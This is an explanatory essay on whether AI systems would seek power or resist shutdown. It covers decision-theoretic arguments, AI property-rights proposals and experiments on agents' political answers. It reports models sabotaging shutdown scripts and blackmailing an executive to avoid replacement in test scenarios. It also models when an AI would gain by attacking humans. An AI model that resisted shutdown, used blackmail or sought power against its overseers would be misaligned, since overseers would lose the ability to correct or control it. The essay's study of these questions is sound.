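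But resistance can fail. Suppose each ending's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent learns the values only after choosing a branch, and failure is worth 0. Accepting shutdown is then worth 0.5 on average, while successful resistance is worth 0.75 because the agent can pick the best of three endings. If resistance succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth 0.75*p* on average, which beats shutdown only if *p* is greater than 2/3. Adding endings lowers this threshold, but never to 50%. The best of *n* endings is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the agent needs about a 56% chance of success with nine endings and slightly better than even odds with a million.

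These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real system, and they depend heavily on how much worse off the agent is if it resists and fails. If failure only brings the ending it would have had anyway, resistance is worth 0.75*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is more than 0.5 whenever the chance of success, *p*, is above zero. An agent already due for deletion might be in that position, but an agent with years of approved work ahead of it would lose more by failing.

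### Useful to have, costly to pursue

Gallow first objects that Bostrom treats what would be useful to have as if it were rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. A superintelligence that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources first. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with very little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so these people are assuming they know the very desires that, according to the orthogonality thesis, we can't predict.

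His main argument doesn't depend on that objection. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine's desires are random, and assigns an independent random value to each complete way the world might go, including what the machine did to bring it about. In a one-off choice between any two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either one. This doesn't contradict the dispatch agent's three-in-four figure, because that advantage comes entirely from being able to choose among the three endings later. If the agent simply got one of them at random, the longer branch would be better only half the time.

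Gallow does find some biases. An agent with random desires is more likely to favour acts that leave less to chance, and choices that allow more choices later. It also tends to favour keeping its current desires. For example, an agent might have to either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if the values of the results are independent draws from one distribution, keeping them is better two times in three.

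None of this is a bias towards survival or power. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing can lead to more choices later, so an agent with random desires that plans ahead and sticks to its plan will usually play. Eliminating humanity might even leave a machine with fewer choices, since other people force decisions on it. The biases may also be slight. In one of his sample cases with three acts, the favoured act has a 38% chance of being chosen, compared with 33% under an even split.

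Other philosophers have attacked individual parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent still has. This may be compatible with Gallow's result, which concerns what an agent's desires favour before any change. An agent could prefer to keep its goals without being irrational if it dropped them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the usual accounts, based on probability or on fit, supports his conclusion about the danger of AI.

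### How much power, and at whose expense?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that he hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. For AI systems to disempower humanity on purpose, they would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Thorstad calls the claim that AI systems would behave this way Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorem of Turner and colleagues supports a much weaker claim, that most reward functions favour keeping options open, which an agent may do in pursuit of a goal such as saving whales.

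He also raises a puzzle about counting options. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps they do, and engineers have an easy fix for power-seeking. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. This response seems more plausible, but it also undermines the original result, because the theorem counted each state as a separate chance of finding something the agent wants.

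Thorstad also argues that the shuffles matter only if an agent's developers could easily have produced one of them by mistake. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the places it can stay in the left-hand room at 2 and those in the right-hand room at 1. It will switch itself off because it acts on its own values, even though most shuffles of those values would give an agent that stays on.

An older model, from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), has a similar gap. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources to wherever they yield the most value by its own standards. The agent will drain a region it doesn't care about, even if humans live there. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) replies that the model doesn't imply that the agent will give the human region a low weight. If the designers gave it a high one, the agent would prefer to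 move resources into it. He adds that these models describe agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent a moral reason not to.

### Trained goals are not random draws

Developers don't choose a model's goals at random. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

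In an exchange on the GreaterWrong forum, Elstner discusses a related limit of the theorems. They describe what happens when someone selects from a whole collection of possible agents, so they don't show that a given agent will seek power. The exchange cites Victoria Krakovna's work as coming closer to particular trained agents. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), she and Janos Kramar consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Those rewards don't determine the value of situations that never came up. If the firm never threatened to switch off its dispatch agents during training, many goals would fit the training record equally well. Krakovna and Kramar show that, under their assumptions, most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown when the threat first arose.

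This reply is better than a general appeal to the difficulty of specifying rewards, but it again assumes that the unknown part of a goal is equally likely to be any of the possibilities. If training on ordinary human conduct leads a model to treat new cases much as a conscientious employee would, counting the goals that fit its training will overstate the danger. No theorem of this kind can establish whether training generalises that way.

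Defenders can point to systems that learned something other than what their developers wanted, and Thorstad collects several examples. Sometimes the reward was badly specified. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the goal generalised badly. An agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore chests when keys were plentiful. Developers may also fail to notice a bad goal, since a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to say so.

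Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but asks how severe it will be. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The tomato and key agents were simple programs, whereas language models learn from text about nearly everything people care about. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

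That answer shows that the model can give the right reasons when asked, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do with laboratory access and a deadline. A model can describe a norm and then break it, so both sides need behavioural tests.

### Tests on language models

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the non-profit Palisade Research, ran the best-known shutdown test, published in 2025 as *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave thirteen models simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by rewriting the script. In the most extreme condition, one model interfered in 97% of runs despite being instructed to allow the shutdown.

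The results varied greatly between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the findings for the other twelve models could well be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It accepts that some leading systems may resist in some situations, but questions whether this shows that future systems will resist when the consequences would be catastrophic. The results also depend heavily on whether a model has been clearly asked to shut down and given a clear reason.

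The wording of the instructions mattered. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were trying to reconcile instructions to finish the problems and to permit shutdown. The models they tested stopped resisting when told that permitting shutdown took priority. Schlatter and colleagues still found that some models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed to allow it, so ambiguity can't explain every case. But a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its problems may simply have learned in training that finishing tasks earns rewards. That would fit Omohundro's account, in which an AI values survival only as a means to finish its task, but it would also fit a habit with no plan behind it.

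Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in a fictional company. Each managed company email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful options, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

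Critics reasonably call such set-ups contrived. A model trained on thrillers could recognise a convenient affair as a cue for blackmail. Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in under 7% of those where it said the scenario was a test. This counts against the idea that it was playing along with what it knew was an exercise. It does not rule out imitation, because a model can take a scene to be real and still continue it as a thriller would.

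The tests also used models that are now more than a year old, and they are better evidence of what models can do under pressure than of how often they would do it in ordinary use. To show that a model seeks power as a means to its goal, researchers would have to vary the goal and surroundings and find that the model sought power wherever it helped, and much less where it was useless.

### Power within an order and against it

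Even a model that passed that test wouldn't necessarily rebel. The theorems concern how many outcomes an agent can reach, regardless of whether it reaches them legally. Money, contracts and public office all widen an agent's options, and so does a seized depot. In Thorstad's examples, earning a salary and robbing a bank both bring in money, but only the robbery is illegal, and even a successful robber usually wants banknotes to keep their value.

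If the dispatch agents sought resources to keep their contracts from ending, they might win new customers and persuade the firm to buy more computers. They might instead hide some of its revenue in an account they controlled. Like forging the share register, that would leave capitalism in place. The agents would even depend on it, since the money would be useful only while other firms accepted it. They would have reason to abolish private ownership itself only if it hindered their goal and alternatives to abolishing it, including ordinary trade, served that goal less well. Bostrom's pi machine needs computers, which it could buy or seize, and we can't tell which it would do from instrumental convergence alone.

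## Would an AI gain more by overthrowing property or by trading under it?

Bostrom's pi machine can buy computers only if people will sell to it and courts will protect its purchases. Otherwise, it may be able to get its own computers only by seizing them. Some scholars therefore want to protect humans by giving AI systems private-law rights, on the theory that a machine that can trade has less to gain from a revolt.

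### What an AI system can own today

At present, an AI system can't own anything. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, start from this fact in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They point out that an AI system, however capable, has no legal rights or duties and belongs to whoever created it, like other software. The owner may copy, alter, restrict or delete it, with the support of the police and courts. If a dispatch agent made its own deal with a customer, the customer could refuse to pay, and the firm could keep any money the customer did pay.

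Several American states have also passed laws to stop this from changing through the courts. The laws deny AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Companies have it, so it doesn't require a mind. Idaho barred personhood for AI and animals in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property. The same year, a federal appeals court refused to accept an AI system as the author of a picture, partly because copyright belongs first to the author, so an author must be able to own property.

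There may be a way around these rules. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, so a machine that relied on such a company could lose everything in one lawsuit.

### Why both sides attack

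Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask what a capable, misaligned AI and the humans around it would do under the present rules. They treat AIs and humans as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes deleting or retraining the AI. A player that ignores the other pursues its own goals. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

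| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. Both attack and end up with 2,000 between them, although they would have had 6,000 if both had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player would gain by changing its own move.

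The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. They reflect four assumptions: a successful attacker gets the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, so peace would also be an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

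They also explain why the humans would attack. If a firm's AI shares 40% of the firm's goals, the firm would prefer a replacement that shares 80%. The firm benefits from deleting the old system, while the system's retaliation could harm anyone. The threat of legal punishment doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects to be deleted and the law has no worse penalty.

### A right not to be deleted

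An obvious remedy is to forbid deletion. Suppose the logistics firm may no longer delete or reprogram its dispatch agents, but can still make them work constantly for its own purposes and give almost all its computers to a newer model. Salib and Goldstein call this treatment exploiting the AI, and it replaces attack as the humans' hostile move.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
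| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The humans do better by exploiting the AI whether it attacks or obeys, so they exploit it. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Both sides do better than they would in a war, but the humans are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

The peace is also fragile. In the first game, the humans got 5,000 when they attacked and the AI didn't. The right not to be deleted shifts 1,500 of that to the AI. Now suppose that a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The first game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division of 3,999 will keep the peace, because the two sides together need more than 4,000. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will attack, and the humans must get more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting the AI, which will then attack.

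The AI also has reason to distrust the humans. Everything this right gives the AI comes from them, so it can work out that they would profit by breaking their promise. If the humans expect the AI to become stronger, they have a further reason to attack while they can still win.

### Peace through many small deals

An AI and its owner could sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it, since a successful attack might destroy the courts and leave nobody to bring a case. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary contracts, in which an AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side failed to deliver, the other could sue.

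In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, so trading is worth more than attacking if both expect to trade for at least that long. The right to make contracts benefits both sides, unlike the right not to be deleted, so the humans have less reason to withdraw it later.

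Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. This is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, all its future deals together are worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, so no number of them will reach 5,000. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. Similarly, an AI that discounts the future by 5% a year should keep trading only if a year's trade brings it more than about a twentieth of what it could expect from attacking.

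The game must also have no known last round. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would have reason to attack just before it. Expecting that, each would have reason to attack one deal earlier, and so on back to the first deal, so trade would break down from the start.

Even if trade is worth more, mutual attack is an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack does better to attack too. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, and it thinks the humans will attack with probability *q*. Trading is then worth 6,000(1 − *q*), and attacking is worth 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better only if *q* is less than one half. If trade is worth 10,000, trading is better as long as *q* is less than five sixths. Granting the rights could also help by showing the AI that people meant to keep the peace.

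Salib and Goldstein argue that trade reduces violence, citing research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Studies of war mostly support the same conclusion. But all this evidence is about humans, who can't copy themselves and seldom differ in ability by as much as people and a future AI might.

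The other private-law rights make the contracts worth having. Without property, anyone could take what the AI earned, and without the right to sue, anyone could extort a good price by threatening to destroy it. Under this proposal, AIs would not get rights to privacy, unlimited self-copying or self-improvement, because these could quickly make an AI stronger or hide its strength. The state could also grant an AI rights on the condition that it not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

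### What could people sell to a machine?

The trading game treats all AIs as one player, which is reasonable if they are copies that share the same goals and can coordinate. It also treats humans as one player, although a single reckless company or government could start the fight. Finally, it assumes the AIs are moderately powerful, with some chance of defeating humanity but no guarantee. Salib and Goldstein put present systems below this range because people can switch them off, and say that an AI far above it might have no reason to bargain.

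The remaining assumption is that humans have something the AI wants. At first they do, because they own nearly everything, including the computers. But once an AI has bought the resources it values most, humans have mainly their labour left to sell.

Machines might take a long time to surpass people at every task. Even then, people could have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they give up less than machines do to perform them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would use computing time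 it could spend finding primes.

Salib and Goldstein largely accept a good objection from critics who expect human labour to become worthless. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from some trade, but it doesn't guarantee people a living wage. If the AI is short of chips, employing people uses little of what it lacks, because people don't need chips to survive. But if it is short of energy, the energy needed to feed and house a worker might be worth more to it than the worker's labour. Such an AI would have reason to take over the power supply and let people starve. The trading argument therefore depends on which resource will be scarce, which nobody yet knows.

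### Property as a rule that machines need

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* tries to show why AIs would respect human property even if people did no work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He imagines people living on rents and dividends while machines run the economy. The machines leave them alone, he argues, because they need secure property among themselves. An AI won't build a warehouse if other AIs may take it, and if it seizes one from a human, other AIs that see this will wonder whether their own warehouses are next.

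Property here is a convention that each party follows because it expects the others to. Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, whose private and state wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because people everywhere would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing. Similarly, a machine that wants paperclips might prefer to own the whole world, but it could earn money and buy paperclips without risking a war.

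In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to retiring to a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who obey the law and respect their property. He argued that if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same laws they use among themselves, the robots' other values matter less.

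These arguments rest on different assumptions from the trading game. Salib and Goldstein can treat all AIs as one player as long as human labour remains useful. Assadi's argument can apply even if human labour becomes useless, but only if there are many AIs that need protection from one another.

### The evidence from War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, Soviet Russia's economic policy from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from peasants, banned private trade and planned to abolish money. Lenin expected success within six months. In AXRP's *48*, a podcast episode where Daniel Filan questions him about the proposal, Assadi says that industrial output fell by about 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their inhabitants. In 1921 Lenin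 allowed private trade again.

Those figures don't show the effect of abolishing property alone, because Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war. The harvest is better evidence for Assadi, since peasants who expected officials to take their surplus had little reason to grow one.

But those peasants produced the grain, whereas the humans in his scenario produce nothing and are more like landlords. States have sometimes expropriated landlords without ruining the economy. After the Second World War, Japan forced landlords to sell most of their rented land to the tenants in return for bonds that inflation soon made nearly worthless. South Korea and Taiwan carried out similar reforms. All three economies then grew quickly for decades, and industrialists kept building factories. Assadi could reply that he is arguing against total expropriation, and that these landlords kept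 their lives, civil rights and some of their land.

War Communism is reasonable evidence that a complex economy fails when nobody's property is safe, which would give AI systems that owned property a strong reason to oppose an uprising against capitalism. But it is much weaker evidence that AI systems would suffer if they took property only from humans who did no work.

### Property for one machine

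Machines might follow a different property rule from the present one. Assadi considers three: property for a single superintelligent AI, for AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating, and for AIs only.

A single dominant AI would not need property, since it would have no equals to fear or trade with. It would also end capitalism by seizing everything. Assadi concedes that his proposal would not protect anyone in this case, so he argues that it is unlikely to happen.

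The usual story is that AI will improve its own software faster and faster until one system is far ahead of all others. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether improvement keeps accelerating depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AIs do the research, better software speeds it up, so each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last and progress explodes. If *r* is one half, each takes about 1.4 times as long and progress slows down.

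Assadi puts the probability that *r* has been above 1 in AI at about 50%, though the estimates vary widely. But past progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not grow much during a sudden explosion, so he puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. He last edited the post in January 2026. The progress of OpenAI's research agents since then is some reason to raise that estimate, though the agents still need people to set their priorities.

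### Property for the best coordinators

If some AIs could cooperate perfectly, they could divide up human wealth without fearing one another. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because they hide information from each other or can't commit to keeping their promises. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Reading each other's weights might not help, because neural networks are hard to understand.

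Filan raises a more troubling version on AXRP, which is that humans coordinate far better than pigs and kill them without worrying about the precedent. Assadi answers that people can't explain a trade to a pig, whereas AIs will be able to talk to us. He compares humans to an ice-cream seller on a beach and AIs to Amazon. The seller may not understand Amazon's legal structure or software, but Amazon doesn't steal his ice cream.

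The comparison leaves out the police, who protect the seller whether or not Amazon values the property system. Humans would need some AIs to do that job. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another, since each theft would endanger them all, but this would protect humans only if the AIs regarded stealing from a human as the same offence as stealing from an AI.

### Property for AIs only

Slave societies show that an economy can protect property for one group while denying it to another. Roman citizens and white planters in the American South had secure property for generations while enslaved people had no enforceable rights to any. The exclusion didn't spread to the owners, because everyone knew which group they belonged to. AIs could likewise decide that only AIs may own things, without any AI risking its own property by being reclassified as human.

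Assadi replies that the line between humans and AIs would not be so clear to the AIs. Suppose there are weak, middling and strong AIs, and the middling and strong ones seize human wealth because humans no longer do anything useful. As he explains on AXRP, the weak AIs can expect newer models to make them useless too, leaving them like the humans, with savings and nothing to offer. They therefore have reason to oppose the seizure. Even if the strong AIs were safe, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same pay, which could cost the strong ones more than they gained from the seizure.

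Filan points out that the strong AIs might also gain from killing the weak ones, because they could then run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi answers that the weak AIs could destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap models will probably always be useful for simple work. Neither answer is certain, partly because the owners of valuable computers would have good reason to protect them from sabotage.

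American slavery partly supports each side. Free Black Americans had reason to fear being enslaved themselves, because kidnappers sometimes sold them into slavery. White Southerners had much less to fear, and they had most of the power. Assadi's argument therefore works best if powerful AIs expect one day to resemble humans in whatever way is used to justify taking human property. An AI that expects constant upgrades may not expect to become like humans in that way.

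He also argues for including AIs in the property system because excluding them would create the division people fear. If the law makes every AI a slave, all AIs have something in common against all humans. In Haiti, where enslaved people overthrew their owners, the new ruler ordered a massacre of the remaining French in 1804. But the rebel leaders had not abolished private estates, and they forced many former slaves to keep working on plantations. A successful revolt by AI slaves might likewise end human ownership of AIs but leave much of capitalism in place.

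### Tasmania and the Cherokee

Stronger societies have often taken land from weaker ones, and Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which the stronger side gained by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. The British settlers who arrived in the early nineteenth century had guns and ships, while the small Aboriginal population had very few kinds of tools. The settlers killed many of them, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, but a Tasmanian Aboriginal community still exists, partly descended from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

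He gives two reasons why AI should be different. The technological gap between the British and the Tasmanians was enormous from their first meeting, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. AIs, by contrast, would develop gradually inside human economies, and would have relied on human property law for years by the time they were vastly more capable. His claim that the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate is doubtful. In the early 1830s, the government's agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded the remaining groups to leave, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they left on terms that the government later broke. The British could break those terms because nobody could punish them for it.

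The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted many of its farming methods and institutions. President Andrew Jackson's government forced them off their land anyway. Assadi thinks this was irrational as well as unjust, since other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the later wars cost more. That may be true, but white Americans did not stop buying land or building farms for fear that their property would be taken next. The consequences he identifies came from other peoples who could still fight, and there may be no such people if AIs expropriate all humans at once.

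### Would owners grant the rights?

Both proposals need governments to take something valuable from the companies that own AI. Few investors would pay to train a model that could keep its wages and leave. Filan suggests on AXRP that AI property rights might really be a way of pausing AI development.

Assadi replies that developers could train AIs that want to pay them back. Companies would then earn more from well-aligned systems, giving them a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objects that if developers can make an AI hand over its wages willingly, they can probably make it safe without giving it rights. Assadi accepts that the rights would have little point if developers could do this forever. But he expects AI values to drift over many generations, and he wants the property system already in place when they do. As a compromise, he suggests that a company could keep part of its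 AI's earnings.

Everyone would benefit from peace, but the owners would bear most of the cost, so fear of a revolt may not be enough to persuade them. After Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislators debated ending slavery because it was dangerous. They kept it and passed harsher laws against Black Virginians. Salib and Goldstein argue that the AI rights they propose would win political support more easily than rights based on AI welfare, because humans would benefit too. A legislature might accept this argument, but the companies would still have reason to lobby against those rights.

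Even if governments granted the rights, the effect would be uncertain. On AXRP, Assadi gives a personal estimate, not based on a model, of a 5–10% chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He wouldn't give property rights to current systems, only to AIs whose desires persist from one context to another, because the threat of losing its savings can deter an AI only if it will still want what it is saving for.

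## Do today's AI systems hold anti-capitalist views?

Assadi's test for property rights, persistence from one context to another, should also apply to an AI's political opinions. If a dispatch agent condemned private ownership one day and defended it the next because a customer had phrased the question differently, the logistics firm could infer very little from those opinions about what the agent might do with the lorries.

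### What models say when asked

Researchers often measure a model's politics with questionnaires written for people. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 such questionnaires to 24 chat models, and most of the scores were left of centre. He also tested models trained only to continue text. They scored closer to the centre, though their answers were often too incoherent to mean much.

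Left of centre is still a long way from anti-capitalist, since a higher minimum wage or stricter pollution limits would only be reforms.

The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, measures views on capitalism itself more directly. One of its 62 statements calls "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need", a slogan Marx made famous, a fundamentally good idea. The test has no neutral option, so people must agree or disagree. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they weren't forced to pick an option. The answers also varied with how the researchers forced the choice and with small changes to a statement's wording. They changed again when the models could write freely.

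A model can also recommend a communist party for reasons unrelated to its opinions. Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, interviews Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University who studied how models advise voters in Japan. When a user claimed left-of-centre views, every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party. The party held less than 1% of seats in the lower house at the time, according to Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, a set of research notes from Hall's lab. Hall attributes the recommendations to the sources available to the models. The major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI models from their sites, while the party's hundred-year-old newspaper has open archives.

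### The overwork experiment

Hall and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen also ran the experiment that led to news stories about Marxist AI agents. They tested whether an agent's working conditions would change its political answers if nobody had mentioned politics to it. They reported the results in February 2026 in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a post on the lab's newsletter.

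The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had it summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently.

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The work | The manager accepts the summary quickly with specific feedback, or rejects adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why |
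| The pay | Equal for all four workers, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or higher for a human-operated system |
| The manager's manner | Collaborative and respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| The stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

These make 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. The agents learned about their pay only after finishing the task. They then completed a survey, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

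All three models expressed less faith in the system after repeated rejection than after quick acceptance, and their agreement that society needs radical restructuring changed most. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the rejected agents' tweets and opinion pieces from those of the other agents.

Sonnet's answers changed on the most topics. They were initially the least progressive of the three models' answers to these questions, but after the rejections they also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, more critical of inequality, and more supportive of AI companies treating their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such changes on those topics.

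### How large was the shift?

The average answers moved by about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Hall and his colleagues also report the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. The largest effect was Sonnet's, at about −0.6, which is medium to large by convention. The minus sign means less faith in the system. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rejected session would show less faith than a randomly chosen accepted one about two times in three, compared with one in two if the rejections made no difference.

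The same result can look small in points and large in *d* because the model's answers hardly varied between sessions. If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 points, a *d* of 0.6 implies a standard deviation of only 0.5. People's answers usually vary more. In a human survey with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same 0.3 points would give a *d* of 0.2, which researchers usually call small. Hall and his colleagues regard their estimates as conservative because the treatment was weak. That is reasonable, because having a few summaries rejected is mild drudgery, but nobody has shown that worse drudgery would produce a larger effect.

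An agent could also become more radical without holding a radical view. If its score on radical restructuring rose from 3.0 to 3.3, it would still disagree with the statement. None of the survey's six topics covers who should own the factories. An agent could favour unions and redistribution and still accept capitalism, because unions bargain with private owners and redistribution taxes them. "Marxist" is therefore too strong a label for what the survey measured.

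### What the retellings got wrong

Press reports tended to describe general mistreatment. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) called the agents "mistreated". The news site Futurism wrote that the researchers had made the job "increasingly untenable", and Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* described hours of boring, repetitive tasks.

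In the experiment, overworked agents revised a summary five or six times because their manager kept rejecting good work without explanation, while other agents had their first draft accepted. The repeated rejections changed the agents' answers. The researchers found no big differences between agents with fair pay and agents paid by coin flip, or between agents with polite and curt managers. This surprised them, given how much people discuss the way models respond to different treatment.

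Which part of the rejections mattered is less clear. The rejected agents did more rounds of work, received no useful feedback and read several extra messages telling them they had failed, and any of these could have changed their answers. To separate these effects, researchers could have a manager ask for the same number of revisions but give a clear reason each time. Repetition would be the more likely cause if the shift remained, and the lack of explanation if it disappeared.

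### A note to the next worker

An agent normally loses its experience when its context window closes, but companies increasingly let agents save notes for later agents on what they have learned. Hall and his colleagues ran a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions to test whether such notes could also pass on the political shift. They asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance working in a different setting, then gave the notes to new agents whose work the manager accepted quickly.

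On average, the new agents' answers shifted in the same direction as those of the overworked agents who had written the notes. The notes seldom mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to be heard. If there were none, the successor was to guard itself against frustration and do the task as given.

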